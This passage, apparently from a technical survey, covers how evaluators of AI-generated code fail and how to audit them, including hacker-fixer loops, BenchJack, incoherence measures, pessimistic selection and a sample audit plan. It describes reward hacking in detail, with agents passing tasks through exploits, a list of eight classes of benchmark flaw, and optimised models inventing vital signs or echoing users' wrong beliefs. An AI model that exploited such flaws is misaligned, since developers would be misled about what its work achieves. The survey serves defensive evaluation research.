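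*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of evaluators that a language model had written to check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. The researchers gave up on writing unit tests for this code and reviewed its decisions on the outputs of the model they were training. Reviewers confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections and found no evidence of reward hacking. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, two wrong acceptances in 101 are compatible with a true error rate among acceptances of up to about 6%.

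The calculation applies only to winners chosen at random. Reviewers should also check suspicious winners, such as a program whose score jumped suddenly, a kernel whose measured speed exceeds what the hardware allows, or an answer that passed only after many attempts. Checking these is a good way to find loopholes, but their fault rate doesn't represent that of all winners.

### Agents that attack the evaluator

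Developers can also search for loopholes deliberately. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common loopholes are by having three frontier models try to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. The researchers told the models to find shortcuts but didn't show them the evaluator's code. The models passed 323 tasks (16%) by using exploits. An LLM judge distinguished exploits from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms in the first 49 tasks they checked by hand. They released the 323 tasks, with 3,632 recorded exploits, as a dataset called Terminal Wrench.

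Their repair method, the hacker-fixer loop of June 2026, has three roles:

- The hacker tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task.
- The fixer changes the evaluator to reject the exploit that the hacker found.
- The solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stands only if the solver still passes.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in one round or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which helps a weaker model find exploits that stronger ones might use later. When several tasks use the same evaluation code, a repair for one can spread to the others.

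For KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash acted as hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attempted 15 publicly reported kinds of exploit. After the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 62% to 0%, and from 76% to 0% without hints. The researchers measured this on only one task, but KernelBench's basic tasks all share the same evaluation code.

The repairs also blocked honest work. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver on KernelBench with a fixed reference solution, which didn't use the standard method of compiling a custom kernel. The repairs disabled that method without affecting the reference solution, so the final evaluator rejected all 99 honest attempts in the test. After the fixer relaxed two of the repairs, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's passed, and the exploits still failed.

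Terminal Bench was harder to repair because its tasks differ more from one another. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, while the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%, even though this run used a language model as the solver. For example, in a task about repairing a statistical model, the new tests rejected solutions that legitimately changed the model's objective.

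Some tasks must be redesigned before they can have a sound evaluator. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the evaluator can't distinguish that from an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues also point out that the loop can fix only the exploits its hacker finds.

BenchJack, a tool from May 2026, audits a whole benchmark at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe its three stages. A coding agent maps how the evaluation works and where it handles material that a candidate could influence. It then looks for eight classes of flaw:

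- the agent and the evaluator share an environment
- the agent can reach the reference answers
- the evaluator runs code that the agent supplies
- text in an answer can manipulate an LLM judge
- text matching is too loose
- the scoring logic has gaps
- the evaluator trusts results that the agent could have altered
- the agent has more permissions than it needs

Finally, BenchJack builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, which confirms that the flaws matter.

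BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four. Three rounds of repair brought its success rate below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. In several of the others, the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, so lasting repairs would have required separating them.

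A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a stronger attacker might still find one. The main results also cover only exploits, so they don't show whether the repaired benchmarks still accept every honest solution. Wang and colleagues also offer developers a checklist of 30 questions. Neither BenchJack nor the checklist is likely to reveal that a benchmark leaves out readability, for example, because an unreadable program that does the task isn't an exploit.

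### Held-out evaluations wear out

A held-out evaluation can detect candidates that fit the visible tests too closely, as it did for SpecBench's lookup-table compiler. But each time developers use the held-out results to decide which candidates to keep, they select for whatever passes that evaluation. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) shows that language models in a search can tailor programs to the known settings of a benchmark, even when nobody asks them to cheat.

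Reusing the same test tasks weakens the statistical guarantee. If a team tests one version of its code-writing system, chosen beforehand, on 1,000 held-out tasks, it can be 95% confident that the measured pass rate is at most 3.9 percentage points too high. If the team has already made 20 yes-or-no decisions based on these tasks, the current version could be any of 2²⁰ (about a million), depending on the answers. A guarantee that covers all of them needs a margin of 9.2 points. After 100 decisions, the margin is 19 points.

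Revealing less information reduces the margin. If no more than three of the 100 answers can be "yes", there are about 167,000 possible sequences of answers, and the margin is 8.7 points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this idea in a method called REUSE, which shows an agent only whether a change was accepted and divides the permitted chance of error among all possible sequences of decisions. An older method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it is a significant improvement.

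These margins allow for the worst case, and the damage is often smaller in practice. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common. Yet when researchers collected new test sets for old benchmarks, most of the improvements carried over. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) suggests that they carried over because a short description can reproduce most successful models, which leaves little room for details of the test data. It tested this on eight datasets with research agents based on Claude. Giving the same agents access to the validation data could make them overfit, so hiding the held-out inputs may matter more than counting how often a team uses them.

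Hiding an evaluation's inputs doesn't help if the evaluation has the same omission as the visible tests. Code with a security flaw that neither checks for can pass both, even the first time the held-out evaluation is used.

### Estimating errors without a reference answer

Every method so far needs a person, a correct program or a stricter test to recognise an error. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between programs instead. A model writes several programs for the same task, and a tool runs them on many generated inputs. Incoherence is the probability that two independently written programs give different outputs on a random input.

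If two programs disagree and the task has only one right answer for each input, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of disagreement can therefore be no more than the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong:

incoherence ≤ 2 × error rate.

If programs disagree on 12% of inputs, the error rate on a random input must be at least 6%.

With ten programs and 1,000 inputs per task, the method detected an error on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where one existed, averaged over 16 models. It gave no false alarms. Ranking the models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them with correct reference programs. For GPT-4o, using 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate on MBPP from 72% to 81%.

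Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the programs may all contain the same mistake. On MBPP, the average error rate was 30% overall and still 19% on tasks where the programs' outputs never differed. The method also needs tasks with a single right answer. Two correct programs could easily give different outputs for the earlier contest problem, which accepts many pairs of numbers.

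Valentin and colleagues measure the errors of the model that writes the programs, but the same idea can help audit an evaluator. If the winning programs from two separate searches give different outputs for the same input, and the task has one right answer, the evaluator has accepted at least one wrong program, and a reviewer knows which input to examine.

### Selecting more cautiously

When developers know that an evaluator has errors they can't find, they can change how they use its scores. Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

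adjusted score = score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an exploit scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and an honest answer scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1, the exploit wins without a penalty. With λ = 0.5, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.75.

Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) estimate uncertainty from how unusual an answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. When the network predicts an answer's representation badly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model scores reliably.

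They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model. With selection by the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512.

Limiting N would have recovered most of the loss without any new method, since stopping at the best N gives 79.3%. But Yu and colleagues could find the best N only because they knew the right answers. In practice, a developer would need trusted labels for the outputs selected at several values of N.

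The penalty worked less well on unfamiliar problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks that the researchers had not used to train the network, accuracy when selecting from 512 answers was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model lowered accuracy in that test. Pessimism also can't detect an error that is common among ordinary answers, and it can reject a good solution for being original, which would be a serious drawback in a search for new mathematical constructions.

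### Where to spend expert labels

Developers often correct an LLM judge by comparing its scores with a few expert labels. If the experts label typical outputs, they may never see the rare ones that the judge overrates, and optimisation makes those outputs more common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a different way to choose which outputs the experts label.

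One method for choosing which outputs to label assumes that an output's true quality is within a certain distance of the judge's score. For each output, the method calculates the highest probability that a model trained on any scoring rule within that distance could give it. It then draws outputs for labelling in proportion to these probabilities. In practice, this means sampling from a model already optimised against the judge and giving extra weight to its rarer outputs.

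In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge that scored the notes rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight notes labelled by another language model, not by physicians, and then trained the model against the revised judge. Before training, 1.6% of the model's notes had three or more invented vital signs. After training, the share was 19.8% when the eight notes were typical outputs and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

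A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief. Before optimisation, the model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising it against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Each question had only two possible answers, which made the ones the judge overrated unusually easy to reach.

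Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify the assumption about the judge. They also tested the method on optimised models, not on best-of-N. For best-of-N, the closest equivalent is probably to label the winners and some high-scoring runners-up, since the runners-up may win once the judge is corrected.

Choosing what to check also matters during training. In simulations, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that exploits became less common when audits covered more of them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used a strict evaluator to check a limited number of programs that had passed a weak one. The best programs to check were from tasks where few attempts had passed. This agrees with the earlier formula p / (p + q), since a passing program is more likely to be wrong when correct ones are rare.

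On programming problems from LeetCode, checking the tasks with the fewest passes first nearly eliminated reward hacking within about ten training steps. Checking tasks in random order left reward hacking at 36–52% and used about twice as many labels. When detected exploits lost their reward but were not also penalised, checking the tasks with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random ones.

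### An audit plan for selecting code

Suppose a company has a model write 100 programs for each customer request and keeps the fastest one that passes the company's tests. The company decides that at most 2% of the selected programs may fail to meet its written requirements. The plan below is an example, and a company with different risks would choose different numbers.

| Stage | Sample | Rule for continuing or stopping |
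|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The full list, plus 20 pairs of programs compared by users and maintainers | Start no search until each requirement has a check or a named person has accepted the risk |
| Known programs | 60 good programs of varied design and 60 bad ones, including mutants that passed the original tests | Repair the tests until they accept all the good programs and reject all the bad ones |
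| Attack | Three attempts per round, for up to ten rounds | Stop after two rounds without a new exploit; redesign the evaluator if exploits continue after ten |
| Choice of N | Winners at N = 1, 10 and 100 for the same 100 requests | Move to a larger N only if at least ten more winners are acceptable |
| Rejected programs | 60 random rejections | Investigate any test that rejected a good program |
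| Release | 183 random winners from new requests | Release if none is faulty; otherwise repair the evaluator and start a new audit |
| Monitoring | 30 random winners a month, plus the ten most suspicious | Stop automatic selection after any serious fault |

At the attack stage, the evaluation function must still accept the 60 good programs after every repair. When choosing N, the number of candidates, reviewers shouldn't know which N produced a program. Suppose that raising N from 10 to 100 improves the result for 16 requests and worsens it for six. If the larger N made no real difference, a result at least this favourable would occur less than 3% of the time.

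For a single release audit, 149 clean winners would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 2%. But a company that repeated this audit after every failure might eventually pass by luck. If the fault rate stayed at 2% despite the repairs, the company would have a 23% chance of passing at least one of five audits. The plan therefore allows a 2.5% chance of error in the first audit, 1.25% in the second and 0.625% in the third. These limits require 183, 217 and 252 clean winners, and they keep the total chance of error below 5%. After three failures, the company should stop and redesign the evaluator. Each audit must use new requests, because the repairs will have removed the faults in the old ones.

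Requiring no faults is strict, since a system with a true fault rate of only 0.5% would pass the first audit 40% of the time. The company could instead decide in advance to review 280 winners and allow one fault, which would raise that chance to about 59%. At 20 minutes per program, this would increase the review time from 61 hours to 93.

The monthly sample is too small to confirm that the fault rate is within the 2% limit, but it has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty program if the rate rises to 10%. Any change to the model, the evaluator or N requires a new release audit. If the company also uses 1,000 held-out requests to compare versions of the system, it should replace those requests after 20 decisions.

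All these figures assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they miss one in five, 183 clean winners support a limit of 2.5% instead of 2%. The company can measure the share of faults reviewers miss by mixing a few programs with known faults into the sample, without telling the reviewers which ones they are.
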